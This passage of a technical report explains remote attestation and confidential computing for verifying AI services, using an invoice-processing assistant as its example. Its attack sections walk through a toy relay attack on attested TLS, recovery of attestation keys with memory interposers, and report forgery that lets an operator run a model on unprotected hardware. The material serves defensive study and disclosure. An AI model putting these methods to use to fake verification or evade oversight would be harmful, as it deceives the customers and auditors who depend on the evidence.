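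Certificate checks can also be vulnerable to replay, since an attacker could resend a revocation server's old response to make a revoked certificate appear valid. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists a field that records whether the nonce in the server's response matches the one in the request.

### What the launch measurement leaves out

In a typical SEV-SNP launch, the measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel, the first set of files the kernel loads into memory, the kernel's command line and the processor's starting state. It doesn't cover disks the machine mounts later, code it downloads or changes that occur while it runs. If the assistant's code is on an ordinary disk, the operator can replace it without changing the measurement.

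Operators can close this gap by extending measured boot to the disk. Linux's dm-verity feature uses a Merkle tree of the disk's blocks to check each block as the machine reads it. If the operator puts the tree's root hash in the kernel's command line, the launch measurement covers that hash and so indirectly covers every file on the disk. Those files can include the agent's code, its system prompt and the model weights. RFC 9334 calls this approach layered attestation and requires that a layer cannot alter the claims the layer below has collected about it.

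Some operators will want to change the system prompt without rebuilding the image. To support this, the measured code can list the hashes of what it has loaded, such as the prompt and the weights, and include the list's hash in the report data. The verifier has to trust that code to hash the files it actually uses. This is reasonable if the verifier can inspect the code, but otherwise the verifier is relying on the operator's word for what was loaded.

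Neither method covers the emails the assistant receives, the notes it saves or the replies from the bank, and the measurement stays the same after a successful attack. Suppose an email exploits a bug in the assistant's mail-reading code and gives the attacker control of the virtual machine. The attacker can then create a connection key and request a new report that includes it. The report will have a fresh nonce, a valid signature and the expected measurement, so the firm's server will send the decryption key to the attacker.

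Recent versions of the AMD report also list which protections against known hardware flaws were active at launch and which were active when the report was made, so a verifier can notice a change. But these fields describe the platform and do not show whether someone has taken over the agent.

### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the performance overhead of confidential mode by comparing runs with it on and off. They used the same server, disks and GPUs for both, with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Both work for Confidential.ai, which develops attestation tools and so has an interest in low overhead figures, although they also report some very high ones.

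| Model | GPUs | Conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 8 | Outputs of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) | 2.8% and 3.6%, in two sets of repeated runs |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 | Same | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | Outputs of 256 tokens | 14.4%, in a single run |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | Software adapted to confidential mode | About zero in one series; median 1.2% and worst 6.5% in another |
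| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Standard software | 34.4% to 38.9% |

Most of the slowdown comes from communication, because the GPU does its arithmetic at almost full speed. Each time the processor submits work to the GPU, the request goes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. With Qwen3.5-9B, the serving software made about 185 submissions for each step of text generation, which adds about 2.2 milliseconds per step. This is close to the measured increase, from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds.

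Bundling the submissions removes most of this slowdown. In a synthetic test with about 181 submissions per step, confidential mode lengthened each step by 140%, but by only 4% when the software sent the whole step as one submission. Qwen3-8B slowed heavily for a related reason. The standard software copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU keeps working, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the copy. Moving the copying to a separate thread largely solved the problem.

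Encrypting the traffic between GPUs is the second main cause of slowdown, and software cannot remove it. Encryption reduced the bandwidth of those links by about 10% to 18%. The slowdown is greatest while the model reads its input, so the average slowdown per token is smaller when the output is long. The invoice assistant may read a long email and produce only a short payment order. If it ran a large model across several GPUs, its performance loss could be nearer to 14% than to 3%.

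Training on eight GPUs took 11% to 13% longer with 16-bit arithmetic for a dense model and a tuned mixture-of-experts model, and 24% longer for the dense model with 8-bit arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation and startup take.

The slowdown from confidential computing on Nvidia's older H100 varies more than Nvidia's marketing suggests. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work for Mozilla's Anonym, tested a single H100 on Google's cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Confidential mode increased the delay before the first token by 21.8% for Mistral-7B and 27.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and reduced total throughput by 15.0% and 17.5% relative to the normal run. The paper reports throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower, confidential throughput. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*,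 found throughput losses of 4% to 8% on the H100, which shrank as inputs and batches (groups of requests processed together) grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200.

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims 98% of normal performance. The Blackwell results suggest that this is achievable with well-tuned software and long outputs, but an operator who turns on confidential mode without any tuning could lose a third of its capacity. For most services, the slowdown therefore seems to be more an engineering problem than a reason to do without attestation.

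### Whom each form of attestation asks the verifier to trust

A program can hash its own files and sign the result with a key on the same machine. This software-only attestation needs no special chip and can catch mistakes such as running an outdated version. But whoever controls the operating system can sign a false result, a weakness shared by Haldar and colleagues' prototype, so a customer who distrusts the operator gains little from this kind of attestation.

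A Trusted Platform Module protects the signing key in hardware, but RFC 9334 points out that such a chip depends on another component to collect measurements and supply them. The verifier must trust the first code that runs at startup, because that code measures what comes next. The chip also doesn't hide the machine's memory from its administrators.

Amazon's Nitro Enclaves provide attestation rooted in the cloud provider. The customer who rents the server starts an isolated virtual machine on it, but cannot log in to that machine or read its memory. Amazon's hypervisor enforces the isolation and measures the image, and a certificate chain starting from Amazon's root key authenticates the signed report. If the assistant's operator used an enclave, the firm could check the code without trusting the operator. But it would have to trust Amazon completely, since Amazon runs the machine, isolates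 the program and vouches for the measurement.

SEV-SNP and TDX treat the cloud provider's hypervisor as hostile, and the chip maker vouches for the report.

| Form | The verifier must trust | The verifier need not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Software-only | Whoever controls the operating system | Nobody who controls the machine |
| Trusted Platform Module | The chip maker, the startup code and the machine's administrators | Software that loads after the measurements it might want to falsify |
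| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Amazon, for its hardware, hypervisor and signing keys | The operator that rents the server |
| SEV-SNP or TDX | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access to the running machine | The operator, and the cloud provider's hypervisor and remote administrators |
| SEV-SNP or TDX with a confidential GPU | The same parties, and Nvidia | The same parties |

Every form also assumes that the measured program is sound, and none can stop the host from switching the machine off.

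The cloud-rooted and chip-rooted forms differ less than they seem to because, as Asad and colleagues observe, the company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the hardware. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against this company's software, but it relies on the company not to physically tamper with the running machine, even though researchers have demonstrated practical physical attacks. Still, a physical attack requires special equipment and access to the right server, whereas a cloud provider could change its hypervisor remotely on many machines at once. A firm worried mainly about a dishonest operator could reasonably accept Amazon's enclaves. If it also worries about the cloud provider's administrators, or about an intruder who gains their access, it needs a report rooted in the chip.

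## When valid attestation evidence misleads

The invoice assistant's report can pass every check by the firm's key server even when the connection ends outside the measured virtual machine or no genuine chip produced the report. An attacker can cause the first failure by relaying a genuine report from a machine at the end of a different connection, and the second by extracting a signing key from one chip and using it to sign reports about code that no TEE is running.

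### How an attacker relays a report

Most encrypted connections on the internet use Transport Layer Security (TLS). Each one begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on keys. The client sends a random number, its TLS nonce, and a value gˣ computed from a secret x. The server replies with gʸ, computed from its own secret y. Each side can then compute gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper who sees only gˣ and gʸ cannot. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to this exchange, usually from the server.

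Suppose the firm's computer connects to the assistant, and the report contains only the firm's nonce. An attacker who controls part of the network can answer in the assistant's place. In a toy Diffie-Hellman key exchange, g is 5 and both sides keep only remainders after division by 23. The firm's secret is 6, the attacker's is 15 and the assistant's is 9.

1. The firm sends its nonce and 5⁶, which leaves 8. The attacker replies with 5¹⁵, which leaves 19. The firm and the attacker now share the secret 2.
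2. The attacker opens its own connection to the real assistant and sends the same nonce. The attacker and the assistant share the secret 10.
3. The assistant's chip signs a genuine report containing the nonce, and the attacker forwards it to the firm.
4. The firm finds the expected measurement and its own nonce, so it sends its bank credentials under a key derived from 2. The attacker reads them.

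This is a relay attack. The report is new, so checking the nonce does not help, although that check would have stopped the replayed reports that Veraison's verifier accepted. If the report had included a hash of the shared secret, the firm would have found the hash of 10 instead of the hash of 2 that it expected.

The assistant includes the server's public key in its report. This makes the attack harder because the server signs the handshake messages with the matching private key, which an attacker would also need. But software in the virtual machine normally creates the private key, and the chip signs whatever report data that software supplies, so the report cannot show that nobody else has the key. A bug in the assistant's code could leak it, or the operator could have supplied it from outside when the machine started. An attacker with the key could relay the assistant's report and sign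 the handshake.

Weak random numbers could have the same effect. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, an Internet-Draft still in progress, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point to a fault that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while signalling success. They do not claim that this fault exposed any attested TLS key.

The firm can also reach the wrong machine without any key leaking. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), a peer-reviewed AsiaCCS paper, analyses two protocols that send an attestation report in place of the server's usual certificate. The client learns what software the machine runs, but not whose machine it is. The measurement does not include the machine's hostname (Usama and Peg, 2026, conference slides), so an attacker can divert the connection to a machine in another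 data centre that runs identical software. This is harmless if the other machine is equally well guarded, but that machine could be in the attacker's own building.

### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested whether any common way of tying the report to the handshake prevents relaying. They used ProVerif, a program that checks a mathematical model of a protocol against an attacker who can read, block and alter every message. ProVerif treats the cryptography as unbreakable unless the model gives the attacker a key or a weak algorithm, so it is good at finding faults in a protocol's logic. The peer-reviewed paper on this work was accepted for ESORICS 2026.

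The property they checked concerns a client that accepts a report e on a connection with secret k₁, and a server that issued e on a connection with secret k₂:

client accepts (e, k₁) and server issues (e, k₂) ⇒ k₁ = k₂

In the toy attack, k₁ is 2 and k₂ is 10, so the property fails. The property has three versions, depending on which secret k stands for. The weakest uses the shared value gˣʸ, the next uses the key that encrypts later handshake messages, and the strongest uses the key that encrypts application data, such as the firm's credentials. The strongest version implies the other two because the two sides derive the application data key from gˣʸ and the longest record of their messages.

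The seven bindings differ in what the server puts in the report data:

| Report data | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp |
| A separate attestation nonce from the client | No product named |
| Early exporter (a value derived from the client's first message) | No product named |
| Server's public key | No product named |
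| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product named |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems Contrast, Cocos AI, and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group |
| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An early IETF draft |

None of the seven prevented relay attacks. The invoice assistant uses the sixth.

All seven leave out gˣʸ, the secret that the two ends share. Adding it would help, but a report sent during the handshake cannot cover the key that encrypts application data, because that key depends on handshake messages the server has not yet sent. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attestation inside the handshake can at best achieve the middle version of the property.

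"All seven are vulnerable" covers two different levels of risk. If the report contains only the client's nonce, an attacker on the network can relay it without stealing anything, but if it also contains the server's public key, the attacker must first obtain the private key. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, argues that a TEE does not promise to prevent leaks caused by a bug in the program. That is a fair description of the hardware, but customers rely on the whole system, and an attacker with a leaked connection key can impersonate a machine from elsewhere after the original breach has ended.

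### The affected products and the review of Meta's system

CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system. According to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, the flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware and has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, an attacker needs physical access or an advanced side-channel or transient-execution attack to obtain the key. In slides for a July 2026 IETF meeting, Sardar and colleagues note that faulty code could also leak the key, without physical access or such an attack.

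Cocos AI accepted the finding, and its *TLS and TEEs* reports the researchers' result that Meta's Private Processing, Contrast, the consortium's proof of concept and Cocos AI's own product are all vulnerable. According to the Internet-Draft by Sardar and colleagues, the consortium archived its code in July 2026, Edgeless Systems published an advisory the same month, and on 4 September another vendor, Privasys, switched to attestation after the handshake. In August, Cocos AI disclosed a simpler fault, in which its software could accept an AMD report with empty or missing report data. None of the seven bindings protects a verifier with that fault.

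Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to review Private Processing before launch, and six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025 (Trail of Bits, 2026). Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that Meta's attestation reports contained no timestamp or random value from the client, so an attacker who once stole a report and the matching TLS keys could run a fake server indefinitely. Meta responded by adding the client's TLS nonce to every report, which, according to Trail of Bits, tied each report to a specific connection.

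That nonce is the first binding in the table. Sardar and his co-authors say that the review missed the relay attack, and blame the lack of formal analysis. The reviewers' account describes replay but not relay. However, Trail of Bits also recommended a stronger binding than the one Meta adopted. It suggested attesting a value derived from the handshake messages, and named an IETF draft on attestation after the handshake as an example. The replay attack in the reviewers' account also required stolen TLS keys, which suggests that Meta's reports were tied to a key as well as a nonce. If so, a relay would need that key too, and the flaw would be less serious than the table implies.

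Meta does not appear to have answered the criticism publicly. The Internet-Draft lists Meta's updated specification under the sixth binding and claims that it is still vulnerable, but this is the authors' own assessment. The peer-reviewed result does not show that anyone could attack WhatsApp's users in practice.

### Attesting after the handshake

The researchers mainly recommend finishing the handshake before producing the attestation report. The two sides then derive a value from the completed connection's secrets, and the TEE includes it in the report. A relaying attacker has two connections with different values, so a report made for one fails the check on the other. The client must send nothing sensitive until it has checked the report. The server can also produce new reports later in the same connection, which is useful for an agent that stays connected for days.

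Sardar helped write the IETF draft for this method and so has an interest in its adoption, but Trail of Bits also recommended it. Sakurai says only that the method is "expected" to prevent relay attacks.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, a different approach that requires no change to TLS. The client sends its first message normally, then holds back everything else while the server attests that its half of the key exchange came from inside the protected machine. If the check succeeds, the client releases the held messages, and otherwise it drops them. *PRA-TLS* (October 2026) covers attestation of a client application and includes relay attacks in a formal model built with Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif. *Why your RA-TLS private key is the weakest link*, a post on Google Cloud's community site, proposes making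 the private key harder to steal by protecting it with a separate, more privileged layer inside the virtual machine.

Companies that sell confidential computing have objected to headlines saying the technology is broken. Van Lare (2026), writing for the vendor Anjuna in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, says the failure was in a protocol, not the hardware. This is correct for the relay attack, since the attacker presents a genuine signed report and the analysis assumes the hardware is sound.

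Van Lare recommends using conditional key release to give attested machines a secret, then setting up the connection with that secret so that an impostor without it could not join. The binding then matters less often, but the sender still has to deliver the secret to the right machine, usually by encrypting it to a key named in the report, and a leak of that key would expose the secret. Van Lare also claims that diversion becomes impossible because an impostor running identical software "could not attest". But in a diversion attack, the other machine is a genuine TEE running the approved software, so it can attest. The secret would exclude it only if the sender could tell the two machines apart in some other way.

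### Recovering keys from encrypted memory

The hardware has also failed under physical attack. In 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks on server TEEs, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that an attacker with physical access fits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and TEE.fail capture the encrypted data travelling to and from memory. Battering RAM makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so the attacker can reach protected data through a different address. TEE.fail, disclosed in October, works on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of such attacks at under $1,000.

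The attacks exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. The ciphertext C depends on a fixed key K, the physical address a and the data m:

C = E(K, a, m)

Only the data and the address can change from one write to the next, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who sees C₁, then C₂, then C₁ again at one address learns that the first and third values were the same, without decrypting anything.

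This is enough to recover a signing key if the observer watches while the machine signs. In ECDSA, the signature scheme that Intel's and AMD's attestation reports use, the signer picks a new secret number k for each signature and computes

s = (z + r·d) / k (mod n)

Here d is the private key, z is the hash of the message, n is a fixed public number, and r and s together form the signature. While the program calculates with k, it writes intermediate results to memory. Repeated ciphertexts can reveal which results recur, and from these the attacker can work out k. The private key then follows from numbers the attacker already has:

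d = (s·k − z) / r (mod n)

In principle, one signature is enough.

What the attacker can forge depends on where the chip maker stores the attestation key. Sakurai explains that Intel's TDX and SGX (an older Intel TEE that protects single programs) hold it in main memory, so an attacker can extract it and sign a report with any measurement. The invoice assistant's operator could then present a report showing the approved image while running a version that copied every email. AMD's signing key stays in the Secure Processor, where the interposer cannot read it. But the interposer can still expose secrets in the virtual machine's memory, including the private connection key that a relay attack needs.

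TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's confidential GPUs, without breaking the GPU itself. Nvidia's report does not identify the virtual machine using the GPU, so the verifier depends on the processor's report to show that the virtual machine has loaded code that checks the GPU properly. An operator who can forge the processor's report no longer needs to run that code, and can instead send the verifier's nonce to a genuine GPU elsewhere, perhaps one rented by the hour, and attach that GPU's report to the forged one. Both reports pass verification, and the model can run on an unprotected machine.

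### When the operator is the suspect

Intel and AMD treat these attacks as out of scope. As Rezabek and colleagues explain, both companies' TEEs encrypt memory to defend against passive physical attacks, such as reading memory modules offline, but the companies' security advisories exclude active tampering with the connection between processor and memory. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, says in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) that customers struggle to know what they are buying, and that anyone who expected private computing in untrusted data centres should reconsider.

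The exclusion also affects how serious the attacks look in public records. In their Internet-Draft, Sardar and colleagues compare the 7.5 severity score for the attested TLS flaw with lower scores for several hardware attacks, and note that WireTap and TEE.fail have no CVE. They conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is poor because the scoring system gives lower scores to attacks that need physical access, and the missing CVEs probably reflect the chip makers' policy more than the damage an attacker could do.

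The exclusion is reasonable for a firm that rents machines from a large cloud provider and mainly fears remote intruders. Few people can physically reach the machines, and Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider caught tampering with its own servers would lose far more in reputation than it could gain.

The public often wants verification because it doubts the operator. An operator that owns its machines also has physical access to them, so it can fit an interposer in its own building, take as long as it needs to extract the attestation key, and keep using that key until the chip maker revokes it.

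An ordinary attestation report does not show where the chip is, and a verifier normally accepts any chip with a valid certificate from its maker. A dishonest operator could buy one server, extract its key and claim to run in the cloud. The fact that honest operators use well-guarded data centres therefore adds little assurance, because the evidence is only as reliable as the least protected chip the verifier would accept, wherever it is.

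Some attacks on attestation reports do not need physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a software-only attack that let a malicious cloud host read and write the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and forge their attestation reports (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). AMD has issued fixes, and a verifier can reject chips with older firmware. *A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs* found that major cloud providers keep control of critical parts of the trusted software and in some cases intervene in attestation itself, even though the confidential computing model is supposed to remove the need to trust them.

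WhatsApp is a good test of the suspect-operator case because Meta designed Private Processing to keep messages from its own engineers. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's protections do not fully cover advanced physical attacks, and that Meta had to add controls over which processors to trust. Meta also published the identities of its authorized machines in external logs, so a client that checks the logs can reject an outsider's compromised chip. But Meta controls the authorized machines, so users still depend on its physical security and honesty. In the Electronic Frontier Foundation article *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question whether TEEs on a company's servers solve the problem for private messaging.

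### Proving where a machine is

Several proposals add evidence about who has custody of a machine. Rezabek and colleagues combine the TEE's report with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. Because an attacker might try to pair a TPM report from a real data centre with a TEE report from a machine at home, code inside the virtual machine links the two reports, and the verifier compares their shared startup measurements. The prototype runs on Intel TDX machines in Google's cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP does not yet fit the design because it cannot record measurements after launch the way TDX does.

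Sakurai's TEE Anchor does not use the TPM. An organization reads the unique identifier of each processor it owns, then signs and publishes a certificate containing that identifier. After the usual checks, the verifier compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the chip's evidence. Evidence signed with a key extracted from another chip fails this comparison, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware.

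Sakurai also describes three related schemes. AMD can give a registered cloud provider a signing key of its own, called a VLEK, and Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) let an owner sign for its machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the design by Rezabek and colleagues, keeps a public registry of chips and their locations.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Supported TEEs | Main drawback |
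|---|---|---|---|
| AMD VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | SEV-SNP | Apparently not open to other organizations |
| Intel POE | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX | The owner may be the suspect |
| Rezabek and colleagues' design | The cloud provider, through the TPM's certificate | TDX so far | A TPM report takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, and TPMs have flaws of their own |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization that issues certificates | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA (tested only in emulation) | Only as good as that organization's physical security |
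| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organizations, by majority vote | Chips with a unique identifier | Expensive checks, such as physical visits |

All five move trust to whoever vouches for the machine. If the invoice assistant's operator rents from an independent cloud provider, the provider's certificate is useful evidence, because the operator would need the provider's help to tamper with the hardware. If the operator owns the machines and signs its own certificates, an outsider learns only that the operator claims the machines. The Alliance's registry seems to fit that case best, because the operator cannot add a machine by itself. But a visit only shows where a chip was on one day, so the registry also needs something like the Alliance's tamper-evident radio tags.

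Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor also mitigates relay attacks, but this depends on connection keys leaking only through physical attacks. If a software bug leaks the key, the attacker can relay a report from the organization's own machine, and the identifier will match because the report comes from that machine. A verifier therefore needs both a check on the machine's custody and a report tied to the finished connection.

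A lasting fix would change the memory encryption so that writing the same data twice produces different ciphertexts. Intel's older SGX for consumer processors did this and resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Even if new chips fixed the problem, old ones would stay in use, and a verifier that still accepted their reports would remain exposed to keys extracted from them.

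## Open source code, reproducible builds and public logs

Even a genuine report from a well-guarded chip identifies the invoice assistant's image only by a hash, such as 9f3a…. To find out what the image does, an outsider must be able to read the source code and confirm that it produces an image with that hash, because the operator could publish one program and run another.

### Reproducible builds

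A compiler translates source code into the program file that a machine runs, and the translation is hard to reverse. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and follows the same instructions gets an identical file. An outsider could then check the assistant in four steps:

1. Download the source code, the build instructions, and the exact compiler and packages they name.
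2. Build the virtual machine's image.
3. Repeat the chip's page-by-page hashing to compute the launch measurement for that image.
4. Compare the result with the measurement in the attestation report.

If the two match, the outsider knows which source code to read.

Most software does not build reproducibly by default. Compilers and packaging tools often record the time of the build or the folder where it ran. An archive may list its files in the order the disk returned them. Build instructions that specify the "latest" version of a package produce a different program after the package's next release. Any of these differences changes the hash, and the new hash doesn't show whether the cause is a timestamp or a backdoor. Developers remove these differences one at a time, for example by using a fixed date, sorting file lists and specifying each package by its hash. They also have to keep signatures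 separate from the files being compared, because outsiders can't reproduce a signature without the signing key.

A matching build is useful only if people have reviewed the source it was built from. In 2024, a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, turned out to have planted a backdoor in it. Part of the malicious code was in the release archive but not in the public repository where developers normally read the code. A reproducible build from that archive would have reproduced the backdoor, so a verifier should build from the source that reviewers see. A corrupted compiler could also add a backdoor to everyone's builds, which would still match, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained in 1984. Detecting that requires a second, unrelated compiler.

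In practice, reproducible builds do not cover model weights. Training a large model is expensive, the data is usually private, and arithmetic spread over many GPUs rarely gives exactly the same result twice. Outsiders can check that the assistant loaded the open weights a developer published, but they cannot rebuild those weights from code and data they can inspect.

### Inclusion and consistency proofs

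Suppose the operator publishes version 12 of the assistant, then directs the firm's mail for one afternoon to a modified version 13. The firm could block this by accepting only version 12's measurement, but that would also block every legitimate update. Instead, the firm could accept any version that the operator has entered in a public transparency log. The operator could still release a bad version, but doing so would leave a public record of it.

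The web's certificate logs are the model for public logging. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a log that lets anyone audit both the certificate authorities and the logs themselves. Google's *Transparent Logging* covers software that extends the method to any kind of data.

The log keeper stores the entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs a checkpoint, which contains the tree's root and the number of entries. An inclusion proof is a Merkle proof that one entry is in the tree. The firm uses it to recompute the root from the entry for version 13, then compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. In a log of about a million entries, the proof has 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, 640 bytes in total. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof.

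A consistency proof shows that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one. Take the tree of four payment records a, b, c and d, whose root is R₄ = H(left, right). After the log keeper adds e and f, the new root is

R₆ = H(R₄, H(H(e), H(f)))

Someone who saved R₄ needs only one more value, H(H(e), H(f)), to compute R₆ and compare it with the new checkpoint. If the log keeper had altered b in the meantime, the left half of the new tree would no longer hash to R₄ and the check would fail. For a large log, the check needs roughly one hash per level of the tree, so it takes little computation. Google (2023) explains that anyone who keeps track of the latest root also keeps track of all earlier entries.

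Google applies both proofs to its Pixel phones. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*, each log entry includes a digest of a phone's system images, and the owner can read this digest from the phone and look it up in the log. Owners who never do this check get little direct protection from the log, whereas Chrome automatically checks that new web certificates have been logged.

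### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest log keeper can pass both checks by keeping two logs. It shows the firm a log that contains the modified version 13 and shows everyone else a log without it. The firm's inclusion proof is valid, and each log is consistent with its own past. Security researchers call this a split view.

The log keeper can never merge the two logs again, because no consistency proof can connect them. If the firm compares its checkpoint with anyone else's, it will discover the deception, and the log keeper's signatures will prove who was responsible. But most users of a log would never make that comparison.

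Independent witnesses can check that the log keeper shows everyone the same log. Each witness stores the last checkpoint it saw and signs a new one only after receiving a proof that the two are consistent. The firm's software rejects any checkpoint signed by fewer than k of the n witnesses. Any two groups of k witnesses have at least 2k − n members in common. An honest witness will not sign two conflicting versions of the log, so a split view requires at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses. If the firm requires three signatures out of five, one dishonest witness could be enough, but if it requires four, at least three would have to cheat. This calculation holds only if the log keeper does not secretly control the witnesses.

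### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a public log of all code that runs on the service (PCC), which Apple's phones check before sending a request. A load balancer that doesn't know who is asking proposes a small set of machines. The phone checks their certificates and attestation reports, compares the measurements with the log, and encrypts the request's key only for machines that match.

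The measurement covers an unusually large share of the system. A PCC server can run only code that Apple has signed for it, and nobody can add code while it runs. Apple also left out remote shells and general-purpose logging, which administrators of ordinary services could use to reach users' data.

Apple promises to publish every production image within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if the relevant software update comes out first. A phone may therefore trust a release for up to three months before outsiders can inspect it. This delay postpones detection but doesn't prevent it, because if Apple published a clean image in place of a bad one, its hash would not match the one in the log.

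Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with an Apple-silicon Mac and at least 16 gigabytes of memory check the log's consistency, download a release, run it with minor changes in a virtual machine and send requests to demonstration models. Apple also publishes the source code of some components, including the code that creates and checks attestations, under a licence that limits its use. It offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code on the service, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code.

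Apple does not publish the full source code for Private Cloud Compute, and its builds are not reproducible. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, add that the program files lack symbols, the names that help a reader understand the code. Open cryptographic auditing requires the evidence, the code it refers to and the checking tools to be public, so it is only partly possible here. An outsider can confirm that a program file is the one in the log, but not that it came from the published source.

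Dittmar and colleagues concluded that a security check in the published source code for Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) does not seem to be active. A device uses a long-lived token to prove that it may use PCC, and exchanges that token for batches of one-time tokens that authorize individual requests. The published code checks the signature on the long-lived token, but when the researchers overwrote that signature with zeros, the servers still processed requests that came with a valid one-time token. The researchers could also use the same "one-time" token between two and five times.

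These flaws do not let an attacker read other people's requests, and the missing check could be due to a setting rather than different code. Either way, someone who had read only the source would have been wrong about what the service does. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the checks.

The researchers also reverse-engineered the phone and Mac software and confirmed that it uses the PCC protocol. This matters because Apple writes both the servers' software and the program that decides whether to trust the servers. A hidden exception in the phone's software could defeat the log without any change to the servers.

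In June 2026, Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres (Help Net Security, *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*, 2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that these machines handle the most demanding tasks, including agents' use of tools. They combine Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Two additions address attacks that extract a key from a single chip. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet, which should help exclude a compromised chip from elsewhere. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two trust roots from independent vendors, so a forged Intel report alone should not be enough to pass attestation.

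Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. It promised to publish all program files for the new machines, give researchers access to live ones, and update its security guide later in 2026. Physical security is harder to open to public checking. Apple publishes a quarterly, accountant-style SOC 3 report on how it installs and checks PCC machines, but outsiders can read only the conclusions and cannot repeat the examination.

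### What outside reviews found at Meta and Google

In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promised that independent researchers would be able to verify Private Processing continuously. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), Cloudflare maintains logs of the TEE images and of hashes of the language model's prompts, and Fastly relays requests between users and Meta. Meta would need Cloudflare's help to present a split view, which makes one harder to create than if Meta kept the logs itself. Logging the prompt hashes is also useful because a changed prompt can change what a model does with a message even if all the code stays the same.

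Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight rated high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. One of the high-severity issues was the lack of freshness that Meta later tried to fix. In two of the medium-severity issues, changes of cryptographic keys could reveal who a user was. A server that gives one user a unique key can recognize that user's requests, so keys, like programs, need protection against split views.

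NCC Group's review took 115 person-days and produced 21 findings, bringing the total to 49, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. The consultants mainly read source code in Meta's own repositories, and NCC Group (2025) cautions that no such review could be exhaustive. Researchers reported the relay flaw in Meta's attested connections only after both reviews were complete.

Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own processors. Google's technical brief said that an external auditor had validated the design for the first release and that deeper independent verification was on the roadmap. NCC Group reviewed the system between April and September 2025. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that NCC Group found a timing side channel in the relay that hides users' internet addresses, which could "unmask" users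 under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users makes the timing noisy. NCC Group (2025) also noted that its review covered several components only to a limited extent, including attestation, the relay and the log.

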